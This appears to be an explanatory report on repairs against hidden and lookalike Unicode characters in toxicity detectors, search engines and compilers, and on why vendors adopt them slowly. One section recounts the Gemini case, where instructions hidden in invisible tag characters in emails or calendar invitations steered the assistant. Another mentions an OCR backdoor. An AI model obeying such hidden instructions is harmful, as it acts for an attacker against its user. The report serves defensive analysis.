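### Training on altered text

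Training on altered examples apparently restored the recall that the BERT spam filter had lost to homoglyphs. Cooper and colleagues trained the same detectors on both disguised and corrected tweets, which provides a useful check on such gains. They repeatedly trained on four-fifths of the 700 tweets and tested on the rest.

| F1 score | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 | Detector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
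| Disguised tweets, no further training | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Disguised tweets, after training on them | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Corrected tweets, no further training | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Corrected tweets, after training on them | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Scores also rose by 0.22 to 0.36 on the corrected tweets, which contained no homoglyphs, so much of the gain on disguised tweets must have come from learning this collection's definition of hateful. The score gap between disguised and corrected tweets is a better measure of the damage from homoglyphs. Training narrowed this gap from 0.22–0.43 to 0.05–0.07 for three detectors, but the gap widened slightly for Detector 1, from 0.17 to 0.21.

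The developer needs labelled examples and has to retrain the model when people adopt new ways to disguise text. Training on other kinds of change helps less, as the results for the BERT filter showed.

### Reading the text from an image

A service can use optical character recognition (OCR) without retraining its detector. It draws the message as an image, runs OCR to read the text back, and sends that text to the detector. Hidden characters don't appear in the image, and OCR usually reads a homoglyph as the common letter it resembles.

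Boucher and colleagues tested OCR as a defence for English-to-French translation. They used 500 altered sentences for each of four kinds of attack: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. Their search program had optimised all of these sentences against the unprotected translation model. They resolved the control characters, rendered each sentence in the Unifont font, and read it back with Tesseract, an OCR program they had tuned to that font. This stopped most of the homoglyph attacks and all of the others.

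The OCR repair lowered translation scores on unaltered sentences by 6.2% because Tesseract misread some ordinary text. It misread homoglyphs more often, so the repair protected less well as the number of homoglyphs grew.

OCR may have done less to undo the reorderings and deletions than the result suggests. The researchers had already resolved the control characters before drawing the image, and that step alone could have undone both. The attack program also could not adapt to the repair, whereas an attacker who knew about it could search for homoglyphs that Tesseract misreads.

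The 6.2% can't be read as a toxicity detector's loss of recall. Any misread word can lower a translation score, but a toxicity verdict changes only if the error affects a word the verdict depends on. OCR would also lose most emoji, and it failed completely on the ASCII art in Berezin's tests.

An OCR program can be compromised. *Invisible Threats (2023)* examines a backdoor that makes an OCR model add invisible characters to its output when an image contains certain patches, so the output would look normal to a person checking it. This is less of a risk when a service renders the image itself, since an attacker would have to create the patches with ordinary text. Removing invisible characters after OCR as well as before would stop this backdoor.

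### Treating odd characters as a warning sign

A service can treat unusual characters as evidence of evasion instead of repairing the text. Invisible characters and direction controls are easy to find. For homoglyphs, the usual check is whether a word mixes scripts. The Unicode Consortium calls a string single-script if at least one script contains all of its characters, ignoring those that many scripts share, such as digits. Its examples include lookalike strings that count as single-script, which this check would miss.

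| Text | Characters | Mixed-script? |
|---|---|---|
| Сirсlе | three Latin and three Cyrillic letters | yes |
| СігсӀе | only Cyrillic letters | no |
| Circ1e | Latin letters and a digit | no |
| 𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | mathematical letters | no |

NFKC would turn the mathematical letters into ordinary ones. The all-Cyrillic version is harder to catch, because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike that a check for Cyrillic words that could pass as Latin would flag many legitimate ones. Context helps, since an all-Cyrillic "circle" is suspicious in an English sentence but not in a Russian one.

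Legitimate writing also mixes scripts, so checking whole messages for mixed scripts would flag many Russian posts. Checking single words makes more sense, though it would still flag stylised names such as Teχ and HλLF-LIFE. The Unicode Consortium's strictest settings for mixed scripts allow Latin with Chinese, Japanese or Korean, because writers commonly combine them. Its settings permit Latin with Cyrillic or Greek only if they allow any mixture of scripts.

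Even a low false positive rate can be too high when attacks are rare, as with the tag-character rule on a day with few attacks. In *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection*, Brabec, Šrajer and colleagues (2023) describe a detector that Cisco had run for over two years. It looks for scams such as posing as an executive to get money from a company. They estimate that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 emails is such a scam.

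At the higher rate, a million emails contain 100 scams. Suppose a rule catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary emails, or about 1,000. Then only 8% of its warnings are correct. For 90% to be correct, it could wrongly flag only ten ordinary emails in a million.

Cisco's detector avoids this problem by combining many weak signals, such as urgent wording and a sender who has never written to the recipient before. Odd characters could be another signal. Suppose they are 100 times as common in scams as in ordinary email, a new sender is 50 times as common, and a request for payment 20 times. If the signals are independent, the odds that an email is a scam change as follows.

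| Evidence | Odds of a scam | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Odd characters | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Odd characters and a new sender | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Odd characters, a new sender and a request for payment | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Brabec and colleagues also ran their system silently until it was accurate enough. A service could test a rule for odd characters the same way, counting false positives before letting it block anything.

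A service can also use the warning sign to choose which texts get an expensive repair. Cisco's system handled half of all emails within 50 milliseconds and 99% within a second, and its designers ruled out running large language models on every email because of the cost, though prices have changed since 2023. Most English messages contain no unusual characters, so a service could send only the exceptions to OCR or a language model.

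### Repairs for search engines

Boucher and colleagues propose two repairs in their search-engine study but don't test either. One is to warn users when a query contains suspicious characters, perhaps highlighting them in the search box. A simple pattern could detect invisible characters, direction controls, deletion characters and selected homoglyphs. It would need exceptions for languages such as Persian, whose speakers would otherwise see constant warnings.

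A warning would help people who paste an altered query, but it would not help with hidden pages, because an ordinary query would not trigger it. The other proposal, cleaning the text, can solve both problems if the engine cleans pages as well as queries.

One precedent cited for handling homoglyphs is Punycode, a standard that converts domain names in other scripts to plain ASCII. But Punycode deliberately keeps different names distinct, including "paypal" and its Cyrillic lookalike, so a search engine needs a different mapping that merges lookalikes.

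### Which repair covers which family?

No single step that takes little compute covers all four families, so a service has to combine several. It should resolve direction controls and deletions first, because once the control characters are removed, it can't tell which text they reordered or deleted. It can then remove invisible characters, apply NFKC and map the remaining lookalikes to the characters they imitate.

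| Repair | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs | Reorderings | Deletions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove invisible characters | yes | no | no, letters stay reversed | no, stray letters stay | harms joiners, emoji and flags |
| NFKC | no | only styled variants | no | no | loses distinctions such as superscripts |
| Lookalike map | no | those on the list | no | no | needs updates; can alter genuine foreign words |
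| Resolve direction controls | no | no | yes | no | can reverse Hebrew and Arabic if applied too broadly |
| Apply or reject deletion characters | no | no | no | yes | applying them can erase visible text |
| Correction by a language model | untested | most, with GPT-4o-mini | untested | untested | processing cost; can alter genuine foreign words |
| Training on altered text | yes, if in the training data | mostly, if in the training data | little evidence | little evidence | labelled examples and retraining |
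| OCR, after resolving control characters | yes | most | yes | yes | 6.2% lower translation scores; processing cost |
| Warning sign | detects | detects mixed words, misses all-Cyrillic ones | detects | detects | false positives |

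## Why do repairs reach services slowly?

In 2021, researchers at Cambridge told companies about imperceptible changes to text. Before then, a Google query containing 250 invisible joiners returned no results. When Boucher and colleagues tested search engines in 2023, Google handled joiners but not homoglyphs or zero-width spaces, and Bing handled none of the three. There is even less evidence about toxicity detectors. The researchers quote no explanation from any detector vendor, so the reasons for the delay have to come mostly from comparisons with other software.

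### Did the disclosure change Google's search engine?

One could infer that Google repaired its search engine because of the disclosure. It does seem to have repaired Google Translate. Boucher writes in his thesis that the service apparently became robust against homoglyphs and invisible characters, though not against direction controls.

Google may instead ignore joiners because Persian and several Indic scripts need them. The 2023 results fit this explanation better. A repair aimed at the attack would presumably have covered zero-width spaces, the researchers' usual example of an invisible character, and the repair in Translate also covered homoglyphs. But Persian needed joiners before 2021 too, so language support doesn't explain why the earlier query failed.

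Google may instead have rejected that query for its length, or because 250 joiners looked suspicious, even if it already ignored joiners in normal numbers. The 2023 tests were milder, with one joiner between each pair of adjacent letters in a title or up to nine in a question. Google's treatment of joiners may therefore not have changed between 2021 and 2023. Only Google could check this, since nobody else can rerun its 2021 search engine.

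A company that makes a repair after receiving a report may also have made it anyway. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) used a comparison group to check for this. The researchers looked for security weaknesses at 129 organisations from the outside, and in March 2026 they emailed reports covering 40 of them. Eight months later, about half of the serious flaws were gone, and the rate was the same whether or not an organisation had received a report. Without the comparison group, the researchers could easily have attributed the repairs to their emails.

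### What the suppliers of language software did

The Cambridge researchers told four suppliers of large language-processing systems about the problem before publishing. A year later only Google had done anything, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, although the researchers had heard that Microsoft was working on a fix. In his thesis, submitted in December 2023, Boucher wrote that "virtually no changes" had followed in over two years, except in Google Translate. He doesn't mention the Microsoft fix, so it had either not shipped or made no difference that he noticed.

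Neither account describes a repair to a toxicity detector or quotes a supplier's reply. Boucher and colleagues also notified both search companies before publishing their 2023 study, and they again report no reply.

Companies often don't answer security reports of any kind, so silence is weak evidence of how a company views altered text. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) examined services that expose user data through links in text messages. After reporting the problem, the researchers heard nothing from 132 services and couldn't reach another 27. One provider said it had mistaken their report for a scam because it received so many fake bug reports.

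### The same trick in source code

The response to a similar problem in programming is much better documented. In June 2021, Boucher and his supervisor, Ross Anderson, realised that direction controls could disguise source code. A reviewer sees a harmless program, but the compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, reads the code in a different order. Boucher and Anderson called the attack Trojan Source and analysed the response in *Talking Trojan* (2022).

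| | Language software | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers told before publication | 4 | 19 |
| How the researchers reported it | contacts at each company | security reporting channels |
| Public identifiers for the flaw | none mentioned | 2 |
| Fixed publication date | none mentioned | 99 days after the first report |
| Repairs described | Google Translate, in part | 11 products |

The researchers first wrote to 13 companies and open-source projects. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates security reports, later helped them reach six more. They published on 1 November 2021, and many of the repairs came out at the same time. Three code-hosting sites, four editors and four compiler projects made changes, among them GitHub, Visual Studio Code and the programming language Rust.

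The abstract of Boucher's thesis claims patches to "dozens" of products, but he describes public patches for only these 11. The 11 can't be used to calculate a success rate for the 19 recipients, because one of the projects, Julia, wasn't a recipient and some companies own several of the products. Light Blue Touchpaper says only that most of the affected teams acted, some after "a bit of prodding".

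Some of the repairs were narrow. GitHub and Bitbucket made direction controls visible but did nothing about homoglyphs or other invisible characters. GitLab also highlighted homoglyphs. The good record in source code therefore comes mainly from handling one small set of characters that programmers rarely need.

Getting a report read took effort. Five of the first 13 recipients used outside companies to screen reports. These companies often replied within hours, but closed many reports as harmless because they were looking for familiar types of flaw. Asking for a review by the recipient's own staff usually solved this. Nine of the 13 recipients offered rewards for reporting flaws, and five of them paid a total of $11,232, two after initially refusing.

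Some teams declined to make changes. Oracle, which maintains the programming language Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug". The team behind Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, also said it wasn't a bug, and pointed out that users would see a warning only once a program was running, when a false alarm could do more damage. Python's developers said they might address the problem in a later version. The researchers received no commitment from the Go or C# teams.

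The two disclosures, which the researchers treat as a natural experiment, differed in more than the type of software. The researchers didn't use bug bounty programs for the language software because they assumed these programs wouldn't accept machine-learning flaws. The source-code teams faced a publication date and much more press coverage. Their repair was also easier, since an editor can show a warning and let the programmer decide, while a detector has to score the text on its own. The comparison shows that companies can respond to a Unicode problem within 99 days, but it can't determine which of these differences explains why detector vendors didn't.

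### Documented and inferred reasons

Boucher suggests several causes for the difference. Retraining a large model takes time and money, data scientists are less used to shipping urgent patches than operating system developers are, and people expect less dependability from machine learning. He also mentions that the press lacks interest and that the technology and its market are immature. These are a well-placed observer's guesses, and he doesn't attribute any of them to a supplier.

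For the seven explanations below, "documented" means that a company gave the reason itself or that researchers observed it in practice. None of the seven is documented as the cause of delay for a toxicity detector.

| Proposed reason | Status |
|---|---|
| API provider and website leave the repair to each other | documented for source code, inferred for detectors |
| Companies don't class the problem as a security flaw | documented for source code and an AI assistant, inferred for detectors |
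| The problem has no shared identifier or regression test | effect of identifiers observed for source code, inferred for detectors |
| Customers must reset their thresholds after a model change | inferred |
| Other layers already catch most spam | the layers are documented, their effect on priorities is inferred |
| Companies measure accuracy on ordinary text | inferred |
| The harm falls on users rather than vendors | inferred |

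### Whose job is the repair?

civictech.guide, a directory of civic technology, lists uses of Perspective that range from sorting comments for moderators to giving commenters immediate feedback. In each case, either the API provider or the website could clean the text first. The provider can argue that the website knows which languages its users write in, and the website can argue that it pays, or at least relies on, the provider to read comments correctly.

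Boucher observed this kind of blame shifting in source code, where the language and the editor can each block the attack. Oracle, for example, replied that review tools should look for suspicious code and that the Java team doesn't provide such tools.

Divided responsibility doesn't always prevent repair, though, since language and editor teams both made changes. A division between organizations also can't explain the search results, because Microsoft controlled both Bing's index and its query handling and could have cleaned both. Boucher thinks responsibility can also be divided within a single company, with the security and machine-learning teams each expecting the other to act. That would explain Bing's results, but he offers no account from inside Microsoft.

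### Do vendors treat invisible characters as a security bug?

According to Cyber Security News, the security company FireTail told Google on 18 September 2025 that its AI assistant Gemini followed instructions hidden in tag characters, and Google sent a "no action" reply. A user who asks Gemini to summarize an email or calendar invitation can't see such instructions in it.

Google's reasons, as relayed by FireTail, are that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving a person, and that a change "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes both statements. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) notes that Google's position leaves the responsibility with the user.

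That is hard to defend when users can't see the characters. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude seemed to remove them, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. FireTail had something to gain from the publicity, since it developed detection for this attack. Removing the characters is evidently feasible in a large assistant, but vendors disagree about whether they are responsible for doing so. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident, partly because competitors had dealt with similar problems.

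The reply doesn't show how Google would classify a report about Perspective. Hidden instructions make an assistant act for an attacker, while a disguised insult makes a detector return a score that is too low. The low score looks even more like an ordinary model error, so a vendor could more easily send the report to the team that handles accuracy. This is an inference, because the researchers never submitted their detector results to a reward program.

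### Identifiers and regression tests

The Trojan Source researchers obtained two CVE numbers, the identifiers that companies use to track known security flaws. They had hoped that one of the recipients of their report would issue a number, but none did, perhaps because firms don't want to be associated with a flaw that affects a whole industry. MITRE, the organisation behind the system, issued both on the day the researchers asked. Recipients then gave the report noticeably more attention, even though MITRE doesn't seem to judge whether a reported flaw is real.

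If a flaw has a numbered identifier, a website operator can ask a supplier whether it has fixed that specific flaw. If the operator asks more generally whether the detector handles strange characters, the supplier can easily answer with a vague yes.

Developers repeat a regression test after each change to check that an old fault hasn't returned. No such test is in place here, although the researchers published their attack program and all their altered examples. Agreeing on a pass mark is harder than finding material. A compiler test can simply check for a warning about a direction control, but a detector can be partly repaired, as when its recall on altered text rises from 15% to 60%.

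A known weakness can easily survive if nobody tests for it. In 2026, Creanga and Dinu found that a method Wolff and Wolff had published in 2020 still worked against an open detector of machine-written text. A downloaded model doesn't change unless someone releases a new version and its users adopt it.

The way companies pay for reported flaws also slows repairs. To the best of Boucher's knowledge, no major company pays for a flaw reported through CERT/CC. A researcher who wants the money therefore has a reason to approach paying companies one by one and leave out the rest. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) calls this conflict of incentives "potentially dangerous" in its summary of the disclosure. This conflict matters for altered text because the same characters affect many suppliers at once.

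### Thresholds and the cost of a change

A retrained model can return different scores for ordinary comments, so customers may have to choose new thresholds. In 2017, a site with a threshold of 0.92 would have flagged none of the nine unaltered phrases in the two early tests of Perspective. A year later, it would have flagged at least one. Vendors have good reason not to impose such changes on their customers very often.

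This explains why retraining is delayed, but not why text cleaning is. If cleaning leaves a comment unchanged, the same model gives it the same score, and no threshold has to change. Only comments with unusual characters can get a different score.

The computing power needed for simple text cleaning is also a poor explanation for the delay. Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day. If cleaning took a tenth of a millisecond per request (an assumed figure), one processor core could clean a day's requests in about 14 hours. Testing the change in many languages would probably cost far more than running it.

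### What accuracy figures leave out

A detector can have a good accuracy figure and still fail on altered text, because altered text is usually a small part of the test. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of ordinary comments and 40% of altered ones, and one comment in 500 is altered. Its overall accuracy is

0.998 × 95% + 0.002 × 40% = 94.9%.

Fixing the problem completely would raise overall accuracy by about a tenth of a point, so a team that chooses its projects by that measure would hardly notice the benefit. Not all vendors ignore altered text, however, as Jigsaw's tests of its character-level model show.

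The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require a separate error figure for altered text. Article 15 requires online services, apart from small ones, to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Under Article 42, very large platforms must break these down by official EU language. Neither article mentions altered text, so a platform can report a single figure for ordinary traffic in each language. The duty applies to the online service, not to a company that only supplies it with a detector.

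Article 34 comes closer by requiring very large platforms and search engines to consider how intentional manipulation of their service affects the risks they assess. A platform could include character-level obfuscation in that assessment, but the article doesn't require it to report its detectors' recall on altered comments.

### Who bears the harm?

When a disguised insult gets through, the person it targets suffers, and the website may lose a user. The API provider loses something only if the website notices and changes supplier. Suppose a repair would cost the provider $100,000 and prevent $500,000 of harm, including $20,000 in losses to the provider. The repair would be worthwhile overall, but the provider would be $80,000 worse off for making it. The website could offer to pay, but it would first have to know about the problem, which it can't learn from a general accuracy figure.

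Economists call such harm to others an externality. Boucher notes that a company large enough to own both the detector and the platform should bear more of the harm itself and so have a stronger reason to act. He found that this was largely not happening.

Externalities can't fully explain why detector vendors responded less readily than source-code teams. A flaw hidden in source code also mostly harms people other than the compiler's developers, yet the Rust team was eager to help. A publication date, a recognised identifier and press coverage probably gave source-code teams a reason to act that detector vendors lacked. This is an inference, but it fits how the researchers handled the two disclosures.

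### The vendors' case for a low priority

A vendor can accept the measured failures and still defend giving repairs for obfuscated text a low priority. Most abuse may be in ordinary spelling, and detectors already miss much of it, especially when the abuse is implied. Engineers might do more good by working on those cases.

Suppose a detector misses 25% of ordinary toxic comments and 60% of altered ones. The vendor can either repair the obfuscation problem, which would cut the miss rate on altered comments to 25%, or improve the model, which would cut the miss rate on ordinary comments to 20%. The table shows how many more toxic comments out of 1,000 each project would catch.

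| Altered share of toxic comments | Repair for altered text | Better model for ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 49 |
| 12.5% | 44 | 44 |
| 50% | 175 | 25 |

With these figures, the repair is the better project only if people alter more than one in eight toxic comments. No field study has shown a rate that high on an English-language site.

A mistaken repair can also do harm in languages that need joiners or share letter shapes with English. At 500 million requests a day, a change that misclassified one comment in 100,000 would produce 5,000 new errors daily. The benefit might not last either, because people trying to evade the detector could switch to slang, screenshots or implied insults.

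Microsoft says that spam filter checks unrelated to tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages in the 2026 loan campaign. Google (2025) describes a similar approach in Gemini, which removes suspicious links from its answers and can ask the user to confirm a risky action such as deleting a calendar event. These checks don't depend on how an attacker encoded the text, so they can also stop attacks nobody has thought of yet. A company with limited staff may reasonably prefer them to a list of lookalike characters that it has to keep updating.

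This is a strong case for being slow with homoglyphs, which are difficult to repair without side effects. It is much weaker for invisible characters inside English words, because a service can easily delete them from the detector's copy of the text without the vendor giving up work on ordinary abuse. The argument from layers also applies less to toxicity detectors than to spam filters, because a moderation API that receives only a comment's text has no sender reputation or links to check.

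The case for giving repairs low priority depends on how rarely people alter toxic text. The companies that receive the traffic can best measure this, and a published figure would let their customers judge whether the low priority is justified.

### Perspective is closing

Perspective is unlikely to get a repair now because Jigsaw is closing it. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says the service will remain active until 31 December 2026. It stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and its own move to new challenges. It doesn't mention obfuscation, and the closure can't explain why repairs were slow earlier.

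Jigsaw won't directly help customers move to another service, so each website's operator has to choose a replacement and set new thresholds. This is a convenient time to test how well the candidates handle obfuscation, because the operator has to compare them anyway. The operator could send each detector the same few hundred comments twice, once as written and once with altered characters, and compare recall and false positives.

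The closure also affects researchers, and the subtitle of *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) refers to "lessons for measurement infrastructure". After December, nobody outside Google will be able to repeat the published tests on Perspective or check whether its later versions handled invisible characters better.
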